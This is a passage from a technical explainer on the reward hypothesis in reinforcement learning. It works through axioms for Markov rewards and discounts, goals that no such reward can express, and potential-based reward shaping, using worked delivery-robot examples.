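Preferences over lotteries can show that two differences in utility are equal. If an agent is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). This means A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D. Lotteries with uneven chances can show that one difference is half another, or any other multiple of it.

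Bowling and colleagues use this to state their new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, purely in terms of preferences. It requires each step t to have a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for all lotteries A and B over histories,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A.

Here t·A is the lottery A with step t added at the front of every history. Putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference between them by γ(t), which must be the same for every A and B.

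If γ(t) = 1, the agent is indifferent between an even chance of t·A or B and an even chance of t·B or A, so it doesn't mind whether t delays A or B, even if A is far better. If γ(t) = 0, the agent is indifferent between t·A and t·B, so nothing after t matters to it, as when t ends the task.

The reward function follows in a few lines. Let A be some history h for certain, and let B be the empty history. Taking expected utilities on both sides of the axiom and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

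u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Since u(ε) = 0, the second term disappears. If we write r(t) for u(t), the utility of a history that contains only step t, the result is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The utility of a run is the reward for its first step plus a discounted amount for the rest. Applying the formula repeatedly to a run of three steps gives

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

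If every step has the same discount, this is the ordinary return. Conversely, preferences that come from any such r and γ satisfy all five axioms. So preferences over lotteries of histories have a Markov reward and discount of this form if and only if they satisfy the five axioms, a result called the Markov reward theorem.

The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, we could also add a constant to u, but requiring u(ε) = 0 rules this out. The preferences determine γ uniquely unless the agent is indifferent between all histories.

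### Testing the owner's answers

The owner's three utilities determine both rewards and one of the discounts. Her rewards are r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1. Since u(ab) = 2 + γ(a) × 1 = 2.5, her discount after a delivery is γ(a) = 0.5.

She has not yet said anything about two deliveries in a row, but the formula implies that u(aa) = 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. She should therefore be indifferent between one delivery for certain and a two-thirds chance of two deliveries, with no run otherwise.

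Suppose she says instead that an even chance of two deliveries would be as good as one for certain. Then u(aa) = 4. γ(a) would have to be 1 to fit this answer but 0.5 to fit her answer about ab, so no Markov reward of this kind represents her preferences. A utility function over whole histories still does. Her answers may be quite sensible, as perhaps the depot pays less for late crates, while a second delivery is worth as much as the first.

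If her answer fits, one more question determines γ(b). Suppose u(ba) = 3. Then 1 + γ(b) × 2 = 3, so γ(b) = 1. The order of the steps matters to her, since ba has a higher utility than ab. The rewards 2 and 1 and the discounts 0.5 and 1 now determine the utility of a run of any length. For example, u(aba) = 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 1 × 2) = 3.5. Any further answer she gives could show that the representation is wrong.

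Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the rewards and discounts of an agent known to satisfy the axioms. It compares only runs of one step or of the same step twice. For deliveries, γ(a) = u(aa)/u(a) − 1 = 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. This doesn't work for a step with a reward of zero, because doing it twice also has a utility of zero, whatever the discount. Finding that step's discount requires a run that continues with a different step.

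### From memorylessness to plain sums

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had published similar results a year earlier, in a setting where the agent sees the state of the world and each step leads from one state to another. They add a fifth axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, chosen from three of increasing strength.

Their weakest addition is memorylessness, which requires the agent to ignore the past when it compares possible futures. If L and M are lotteries over what happens from some state onwards, and h is any history that leads to that state, then

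h·L ≽ h·M if and only if L ≽ M.

This is enough to derive a reward r(t) and a multiplier m(t). Putting a step t in front of every future leaves their ranking unchanged, so u(t·L) represents the same preferences over futures as u(L). By the uniqueness clause of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, u(t·L) must then be a positive affine transformation of u(L), so u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L), with m(t) > 0. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is essentially their own axiom without the upper limit of 1 on the discount. The two still differ when the discount is 0, because under memorylessness a step can't make the agent indifferent between futures it would otherwise rank.

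Memorylessness can let an agent act well without remembering how it reached its current state. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, and every policy has a well-defined value, then some best policy also depends only on the current state.

But memorylessness constrains preferences less than one might expect. An owner who prefers the good version of each leg of a two-leg run could still prefer a run with two bad legs to one with two good legs. Suppose the good first leg has a reward of 2 and multiplies the value of the second leg by 0.1, while the bad first leg has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. If the second leg is worth 10 when good and 9 when bad, the good run has a utility of 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 and the bad run has a utility of 1 + 1 × 9 = 10.

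Additivity rules this out. It concerns lotteries that begin with the same history h₁ with some probability p. If we replace h₁ with another history h₂ that leads to the same state, the comparison must not change:

p(h₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(h₁·M) + (1 − p)K if and only if p(h₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(h₂·M) + (1 − p)K.

Because N and K can be different lotteries, the axiom preserves the size of the difference between L and M as well as its direction. This makes every multiplier equal to 1. An even chance of h or ε is the same lottery as an even chance of ε or h. Additivity lets us put a step t in front of h in the first description and in front of ε in the second, so the agent must be indifferent between an even chance of t·h or ε and an even chance of t or h. In utilities, r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 unless u(h) is always 0, in which case the multiplier makes no difference. The robot's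 owner violates additivity, because it would require her utility for ab to be 2 + 1 = 3, which it is not.

The strongest of the three axioms, path-obliviousness, applies when only the result matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to gymnastics and diving, where judges score the performance itself. Under this axiom, all runs with the same start and end states have the same utility, which is the difference between the values of those two states under a potential function φ that gives each state a number. A run that ends where it started therefore has a utility of zero.

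| Axiom added | What it requires | Utility of a run | What is arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past doesn't change the ranking of futures | Reward for the first step, plus its multiplier times the utility of the rest | The scale of the rewards |
| Additivity | The past doesn't change the size of the differences between futures | Sum of the rewards | The scale of the rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state) | The scale and zero point of φ |

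These results affect how researchers infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. If the agent's preferences are memoryless but not additive, a plain sum of rewards may describe them poorly, and researchers also have to infer the multipliers.

### The discount as part of the preference

The owner's discounts came from the same answers as her rewards, which is how economists generally treat discounting. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans derived a constant discount factor by assuming that a person's preferences depend on the delays between events, not on calendar dates, and that she would rather have a good thing sooner. By contrast, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that engineers often treat the discount factor as a setting to adjust, partly because it helps algorithms converge.

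Changing the discount factor γ can change what the agent should prefer, even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose the robot can earn 5 now or 7 two steps later. With γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 5.67, so the robot should wait. With γ = 0.8 it is worth 4.48, so the robot should take the 5 now. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) states formally that the ranking of histories comes from the reward function and the discount factor together.

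A single discount factor for all steps can't represent every reasonable set of preferences, according to Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. In his example, an agent walks for ever in one direction along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities:

- Staying on the high path for ever has a utility of 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100.
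- From the high path, jumping down to the middle path and then to the low one has a utility of 70. Taking one more step along the high path first reduces this to 60.
- From the middle path, jumping straight down to the low one has a utility of 80. Taking one more step along the middle path first reduces this to 70.

Suppose one discount factor γ, below 1, applies to every step. Each step must then have a reward of 60 − 70γ on the high path and 70 − 80γ on the middle path, which is larger by 10(1 − γ). Over an endless walk, the discounted differences add up to 10, so the middle path is 10 better than the high path whatever γ is. But in Pitis's list, the high path is 50 better.

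The utilities do fit a reward function if the discount can vary. Pitis gives one set of numbers that works:

| Step | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Along the high path | 25 | 0.5 |
| From high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Along the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| From middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Along the low path | 10 | 0.9 |

He gives no reason why anyone would value the paths this way, so the example shows only that such preferences are consistent. A more familiar case is a task that ends, where Bowling and colleagues note that the discount is 0 at the final step and some constant elsewhere.

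A fixed discount can still identify the best policy. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives every action its correct utility, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. On the cliff, an agent with this reward function correctly jumps down to the low path as soon as it can. But the reward function can rank the other policies incorrectly. If a rockfall closes the low path and γ = 0.9, staying on the high path has a value of −30, while jumping to the middle path and staying there has a value of −20, so the agent jumps. According to the table, it gives up a utility of 50 for one of −2. Engineers can ignore this problem if they are sure that the agent will find the best policy, but few can be sure of that.

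Pitis derives his rewards and discounts from preferences over "prospects", which are pairs of a starting state and a policy. He argues against ranking histories because they leave out what could have happened. If the robot takes the cobblestones and the parcel happens to survive, it is unclear whether the owner should judge the run by its result or by the risk. He adds three conditions to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Policies that produce the same behaviour must be equally good. The agent's ranking of plans must be the same just before and just after it takes an action. The utility of following one policy for n steps and then switching to another must approach the utility of following the first policy forever as n grows. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their own approach simpler because it adds only one axiom and ranks finite histories. Pitis admits that it is hard to ask people for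 preferences over prospects.

Pitis's conditions even allow some discounts above 1. Suppose an agent trying to walk along the high path has a 50% chance each time of slipping to the middle one, from where it jumps to the low path. If the discount for that step is 1.2, the utility U of trying to stay on the high path satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. Later rewards get more weight, but the agent is likely enough to slip soon that the expected total is finite. Earlier work by Meyer and Epstein had ruled out discounts above 1 because the utility of repeating such a step forever could grow without limit. Pitis replies that an agent needn't rank sequences that can't happen.

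A discount that varies from step to step can't represent every attitude to time. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but once the 100 days have passed, she prefers $100 immediately to $110 a day later. If she would also choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, then adding 100 uneventful days before both options reverses her preference, which violates memorylessness.

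All these results treat an agent's own random choices like any other lottery. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) instead applies the independence axiom only to chance events in the environment, and derives the rewards and discounts from those. An agent that picks at random may then value its position more than a lottery with the same probabilities, because it could still have picked differently. This would justify the common practice in reinforcement learning of adding a bonus for choosing at random.

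### The agent's goals and the designer's

In these examples, the owner has the preferences and the robot does the maximising. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if it concerns the agent's own observations, so that the agent could compute the reward itself, and objective if it concerns what the designer observes, in which case the designer has to supply the reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) uses the same division of roles, with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob.

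Suppose a customer phones the owner to say that a vase was broken inside an undamaged box. The robot's camera recorded only the box. If the owner's preferences over her own histories satisfy the five axioms, she has a reward function that depends only on her latest observation. The robot can't compute the reward because it doesn't have that observation, so she has to send it to the robot.

Bowling and colleagues assume that the designer applies the discounts before sending the rewards, so the agent only has to add them up. The owner would send 1 for collecting a crate at the start of a run and 0.5 for collecting one after a delivery. Her reward function is Markov, but the robot may receive different rewards for the same observation and action, so the signal looks as if it depends on the past. Bowling and colleagues mention that she could instead send the rewards and the discounts separately.

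The designer can also keep records that the agent lacks, which lets her express more goals. For example, no Markov reward could fit the answer u(aa) = 4. But if the owner logs a delivery that follows another delivery as a separate kind of step, with a reward of 4, the run has a utility of 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, as she wanted. A designer who logged the entire history at every step could represent any preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but her reward function would then be the trivial one again. The reward hypothesis is therefore a substantial claim only if what a single step can record is limited.

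The preferences in the theorem are those of the maximising agent if the goal is subjective, and those of the designer if it is objective. In the objective case, the robot need not have any preference about broken vases.

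## Which goals cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards?

The Markov reward theorem implies that no Markov reward and discount can represent preferences that break any of its five axioms. The theorem covers only goals that are rankings of lotteries over histories. Some ordinary-looking goals fail these conditions.

### Goals that depend on the past

Suppose the delivery robot works in a hospital and makes two visits on each round. Step a is a visit to the east ward and step b a visit to the west ward. The head nurse wants it to visit each ward once, so she prefers both ab and ba to both aa and bb. If a Markov reward represented her preferences, the utility of every run would have the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Then:

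- u(ab) > u(aa) means that r(a) + γ(a)r(b) > r(a) + γ(a)r(a), so r(b) > r(a).
- u(ba) > u(bb) means that r(b) + γ(b)r(a) > r(b) + γ(b)r(b), so r(a) > r(b).

These contradict each other. A discount of 0 doesn't help, because ab and aa would then have the same utility. The nurse's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, since she can give ab and ba a utility of 1 and the other two runs 0. But her preferences break the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, because how much she values a visit depends on the visit before it.

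Many tasks have this structure. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses one in which an agent must go to a coffee machine and then to an office. The agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the task, but its position in the office doesn't show whether it has fetched the coffee. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), an agent must reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order, and the current image doesn't show which of them it has already reached.

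In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues asked how general the problem is. They considered three ways for a designer to specify a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all be optimal while every other policy is worse
- a partial ordering of policies
- a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length

For each of these types of task, "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an example that no Markov reward function can express in a particular environment. One example is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

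The counterexamples are of two types. In the entailment type, making some policies optimal forces others to be optimal too. Suppose a robot passes through two junctions and must turn left at exactly one of them. If left-right and right-left are both optimal, then either turn is optimal at either junction, so left-left and right-right are optimal as well. Some goals of this type can be expressed if the acceptable policies only have to be better than the unacceptable ones, and don't all have to be optimal. For example, if only right-right is unacceptable, any reward function that makes the other three policies optimal makes right-right optimal too. But a slightly lower reward for each right turn makes all three better than right-right.

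In the steady-state type, the designer cares what the robot would do in a state it never reaches. Suppose the robot never gets to the second junction, but the designer accepts only a policy that would turn left there. No reward function can rank this policy above one that would turn right, because the two policies produce the same histories.

Abel and colleagues also measured how common such tasks are in small environments, most with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a reward function could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The counterexamples are therefore not rare, although random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks that people want done.

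The check is efficient. The algorithm compares each acceptable policy with policies that differ from it by one action, and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. But the designer has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of two environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in both.

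Bowling and colleagues explain both types of counterexample with their own theory. The entailment type violates the fifth axiom, as the nurse's preferences do. The steady-state type violates their assumption that policies are equally good if they produce the same lotteries over histories.

### Goals about what could happen

The assumption that excludes preferences about a junction the robot never reaches also excludes some useful goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss "modal tasks", which depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their example is the instruction to always be able to return to the start, which a robot can obey without ever returning.

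Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task in a known environment, some ordinary reward function ranks the policies as the task does. For example, the owner could list every street from which the robot can't get back to the depot and penalize entering those streets. But if someone closes a bridge, the list is wrong. No single reward function works in every environment, unless the task's dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limitation, because much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that the designer doesn't know in detail. Telling an agent to avoid states from which an accident could easily happen may also be safer than telling it to avoid accidents, if the training simulator underestimates the risks.

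A defender of the reward hypothesis could reply that the reward would be Markov again if the designer's observations included whether the robot can still get back. But determining this at every step requires a model of the environment.

### Adding memory to the state

A simpler solution to the nurse's problem is to include a record of the wards already visited in the state. The robot can then receive a reward of 1 for a first visit and 0 for a repeat. This reward is Markov in the enlarged state. The robot also needs to see the record, or it won't know which ward remains.

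A common way to add memory is a reward machine, a diagram of the stages of a task with rules for moving between them. The coffee task needs three stages: no coffee yet, coffee fetched and task complete. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine keeps enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so engineers can use standard learning algorithms. A classical reward machine outputs fixed numbers, so it can't represent noisy rewards, and the paper introduces a version that can.

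Memory makes the task bigger. A record of which of ten wards the robot has visited has 1,024 possible values, and in the worst case the robot has to learn what to do for each. Someone also has to decide what the robot should remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) criticises an earlier design in which the rewards could depend on the entire history. A suitable reward function of that kind would make the machine unnecessary, which brings back the trivial version of the reward hypothesis.

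### Constraints

Suppose the owner wants the robot to earn as much as possible, as long as it doesn't drain its battery on average. If r₁ is its earnings on a round and r₂ is the change in its charge, she wants to maximise expected r₁ while keeping expected r₂ at 0 or above. The robot can make a long round (X) or a short one that includes a stop at the charger (Y).

| Option | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Meets the constraint? |
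|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −1 | No |
| Y | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| M, an even chance of X or Y | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| An even chance of M or Y | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The owner prefers M to X because X violates the constraint. Mixing X half-and-half with Y gives M, which earns 5, and mixing M with Y in the same way gives the last option in the table, which earns 2.5. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so she prefers the mixture of X and Y, which earns more. This reverses her preference between M and X, which independence forbids.

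Her preferences also break continuity. She ranks M above Y and Y above X, so continuity requires some mixture of M and X to be exactly as good as Y. But M only just meets the constraint, and adding any chance of X violates it. Every such mixture is therefore worse than Y, while M alone is better.

Engineers often replace a constraint with a penalty, which here means maximising r₁ + λr₂ for some number λ. X then scores 10 − λ and Y scores λ. The robot always chooses X and drains its battery if λ is below 5, and always chooses Y and earns nothing if λ is above 5. At exactly 5, X, Y and all their mixtures, including M, score the same, so no value of λ makes M the only best option.

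Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained objectives don't always fit their notion of a goal. Defenders of the axioms can go further and call such goals irrational. They can point out that the owner prefers M to Y, but would rather have Y if the coin selects X. She could answer that her limit applies to the average, so an occasional long round doesn't violate it. If she cares about the battery's actual charge over a month, she can rank whole months instead of single rounds, and her preferences may then satisfy independence. The reward would have to depend on a running record of the charge, so this solution also requires memory.

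Keeping the constraint also has drawbacks. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that the best policy may have to choose at random, and that the best policy that doesn't change over time may depend on where the agent starts. With an ordinary reward and a discount below 1, some fixed policy without randomness is best from every starting state.

Shakerinava and colleagues study an alternative that gives up continuity but keeps independence. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except continuity can be represented by lists of numbers, ranked lexicographically, like words in a dictionary. Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness and show that each step then has a list of rewards instead of a single reward. The discount becomes a matrix that multiplies the list for the rest of the run.

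Two numbers per outcome are enough if one kind of outcome is so bad that no gain justifies any added risk of it, and preferences among the safe outcomes are continuous. An unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0), and a safe outcome with utility v gets (0, v). Suppose a robot can take a shortcut with a 0.2% chance of injuring someone or a detour with a 0.1% chance. The expected values of the first number are −0.002 for the shortcut and −0.001 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour, however much more it would earn on the shortcut. If the risks were equal, it would take the route with the higher expected earnings.

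This approach keeps more of the standard theory than constraints do. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if the numbers on the diagonal of each discount table are below 1, some fixed policy without randomness is best from every starting state. However, the robot will give up any amount of earnings for the smallest reduction in risk. The researchers acknowledge that objectives which can't be traded off at all may be uncommon in practice, and that optimising them remains difficult.

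### Caution about risk

An agent can also want a total reward that varies little. Bowling and colleagues describe a task in which the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose a fair coin decides the first reward, and a policy's score is its mean total reward minus three times the variance of that total.

| Policy | Total if the coin gives 0 | Total if the coin gives 1 | Mean | Variance | Score |
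|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the opposite of the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always pick 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always pick 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Pick the same as the coin | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The best policy picks the opposite of the coin's result, so the agent must remember the result. A policy that ignores the coin can't score more than 0.75, even if it picks at random. Every Markov reward has a best policy that doesn't need this memory, so none can make picking the opposite the only best policy. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and repair it by adding the coin's result to the state. A reward of 1 for picking the opposite then produces the right behaviour.

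This repair recovers the best policy but not the full ranking, because the score also violates independence. A certain total of 2 scores 2 and a certain total of 1 scores 1, but an even chance of the two scores only 0.75, and independence requires that chance to rank above a certain 1. The score is also a strange model of caution. Always picking 1 never gives a lower total than picking the opposite, and half the time it gives a higher one, so an agent that picks the opposite gives up reward only to make its total more predictable. Defenders of the axioms have a strong case for rejecting this goal.

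Economists more often express caution through the shape of the utility function. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of its total reward has this preference, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. Such preferences satisfy independence, but Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is fixed at 0.5 or more, two Markov reward functions that rank all infinite histories in the same order must have returns that are positive affine transformations of each other. So no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root or the logarithm of another reward's return. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already received, which a Markov reward does not take into account.

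Some forms of caution fit a Markov reward if the discount can vary from step to step. Suppose each step earns 0 or 1, there is no discounting, and the utility of a total G is 1 − 2⁻ᴳ. Totals of 1, 2 and 3 then have utilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. A Markov reward gives exactly these utilities if each step that earns 1 has a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5, and every other step has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out this exponential form only because it assumes a fixed discount.

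The square root of a total can be expressed as a sum of rewards if the state includes the total so far. The reward for each step is then the increase in the square root, which is 1 for the first unit and 0.41 for the second. With discounting, the state must also record the weight given to later rewards. The agent may have to learn a different policy for each possible total, which would make a long task much harder to learn.

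### Several objectives

People often want several things at once, such as a taxi that is safe, punctual and economical. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace several reward functions only if it ranks policies in the same way as a weighted sum of those functions, with fixed weights.

This excludes many natural rules. Suppose a robot can serve one of two customers, and its owner wants to maximise the expected benefit to whichever customer gets less. Serving the first customer gives benefits of 1 and 0, and serving the second gives 0 and 1, so the minimum is 0 either way. The owner prefers a fair coin toss, which gives each customer an expected benefit of 0.5. But no weighted sum of the benefits ranks the coin toss above both certain options. Her preferences violate independence, which implies that any mixture of two equally good options is as good as either one. She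 may reply that the coin toss is fairer, and that fairness is part of what she wants. A defender of the axioms could accept this and count a fair procedure as part of the history, but every outcome would then need a longer description.

Skalse and Abate's results depend on a demanding definition of a task, in which the reward function must rank every pair of policies correctly. They require this because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. If the reward function only had to make one fixed, deterministic policy optimal, it would be enough to reward each action that policy prescribes.

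A goal that no reward function expresses may still be learnable, but engineers need a specialised algorithm instead of a standard one. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk and some modal tasks. They also suggest a general method for any smooth function of several expected returns, which would adjust the policy in whatever direction increases the function's value.

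Even a weighted sum can fail if the objectives have different discounts. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that values both play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives these values:

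| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play one day, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work forever | 3.18 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play forever | 1.00 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. But the next day it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that each party and the group satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the group is indifferent whenever every party is, and that nobody's ranking of plans changes just because a step has passed. By Harsanyi's theorem, the first two assumptions make the group's value a weighted sum of the parties' values. One step of discounting multiplies the first party's term in the sum by γ₁, the second party's by γ₂, and the group's value of the future by a single factor γ.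 If the weights are fixed, γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ. The group therefore can't have a Markov reward if the parties' discounts differ, even if each party has one.

The solution is to multiply each party's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After one day, the weights for play and work are 0.5 and 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and working immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The state needs only one extra number for each objective, whereas storing the whole history would make it grow exponentially.

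But the solution favours patient parties. After ten days, play has about 0.3% of the weight of work. If a household robot served two people with these discount factors, it would soon almost ignore the less patient one. The first day's preferences also determine what the agent does on every later day, even if the people it serves change their minds. Pitis proposes letting the influence of past weights fade, which gives up some consistency over time. His theorem does not specify the group's own discount, and he considers that choice an ethical question.

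In all these examples, the owner can compare every pair of options, but Abel and colleagues argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common measure. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass. A goal that includes such values violates completeness, and a single reward function would hide this by fixing an exchange rate between them. Abel and colleagues recommend paying attention to what the axioms exclude and being open to other ways of describing goals, without concluding that researchers should abandon rewards.

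One option is to keep a separate reward for each value. Bowling and colleagues report that *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can express strictly more tasks than one can. They add that this violates at least one of the axioms. Like the sets of utility functions that represent incomplete preferences, separate rewards can leave many policies unranked, and the robot can follow only one policy at a time.

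## What do the numbers in a reward function mean?

Two reward functions can look very different and still express the same goal. Suppose the delivery robot is in a corridor with two positions, s₀ and s₁, followed by the customer's door. At each step the robot can move forward, wait or, from s₁, move back. Reaching the door earns 1 and ends the run, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The highest return is 1 from s₁ and 0.9 from s₀, which is one step further away. Waiting forever earns 0.

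Now suppose the owner changes the rewards. Both forward steps earn 0, waiting earns −0.09 in s₀ and −0.1 in s₁, and moving back earns −0.19. The robot no longer earns a reward for reaching the door, but it should still go straight there, because every other action has a negative reward.

### Potential-based shaping

Engineers often add extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise wait a long time for its first one. This practice, called reward shaping, can easily change the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding program for moving towards its destination but didn't penalise it for moving away. The program rode in circles around its starting point. The corridor robot would do something similar if the owner gave it a bonus of 0.5 for each step from s₀ to s₁.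 Going to the door would earn 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, but shuttling between s₀ and s₁ forever would earn 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a safe method. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. States that end the run must have a potential of 0. The owner's new rewards come from potentials of 0.9 for s₀ and 1 for s₁:

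| Step | Original reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| s₁ to the door | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Wait in s₀ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Wait in s₁ | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 |
| s₁ back to s₀ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |

Each potential is the best return from its state, so each new reward measures how much the robot loses by not taking the best action. For example, waiting once in s₀ lowers the original return from 0.9 to 0.81, a loss of 0.09.

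To see why the method works for any potentials, suppose a run passes through states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. The additions, with their discounts, come to

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. If the run ends, Φ(xₙ) is 0, so the first term is 0. If it never ends, the first term shrinks towards 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every return from x₀ therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(x₀). In the corridor, the return for going to the door falls from 0.9 to 0, and the return for waiting forever falls from 0 to −0.9. The ranking of all policies stays the same.

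Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) contains a short argument that helps explain this. Suppose an addition preserves the optimal policies whatever the original rewards are. If the original rewards are all 0, every policy is optimal, so every policy must still be optimal after the addition. The addition must therefore give every policy the same expected return, so it can't change the ranking of policies under any other rewards either.

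### Adding a constant

Adding a constant to the utilities of whole histories leaves preferences unchanged, but adding one to every reward can change the goal. If the owner adds 1, going to the door earns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while waiting forever earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the robot should wait. A longer run collects the constant more often, and any constant above 1/9 is enough to make waiting better. Subtracting a constant favours short runs instead. Suppose s₀ also has a side exit that ends the run with no reward. If the owner subtracts 2 from every reward, leaving by the exit earns −2 and going to the door earns −2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.9, so the robot should take the exit.

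The potential method gives a safe way to add a constant. If s₀ and s₁ both have a potential of −10, every step that doesn't reach the door has 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 added to its reward. The step to the door has 10 added, which makes up for the later rewards the robot loses by finishing. Going to the door then earns 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9 and waiting forever earns 10, so the door is again better by 0.9. Adding 1 to every reward, including the reward for reaching the door, amounts to giving the door a potential of −10 too, which breaks the rule that states that end the run must have a potential of 0.

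In this example, the robot gains 1 for every step of a loop between s₀ and s₁. But no policy gains an advantage by looping, because shaping adds the same total to every policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people sometimes wrongly claim that a loop earns no shaping reward.

### Which reward functions are equivalent?

Whether two reward functions are equivalent depends on what has to stay the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment, with a given discount factor, if and only if they differ only by some combination of multiplication by a positive number, potential-based shaping and redistribution.

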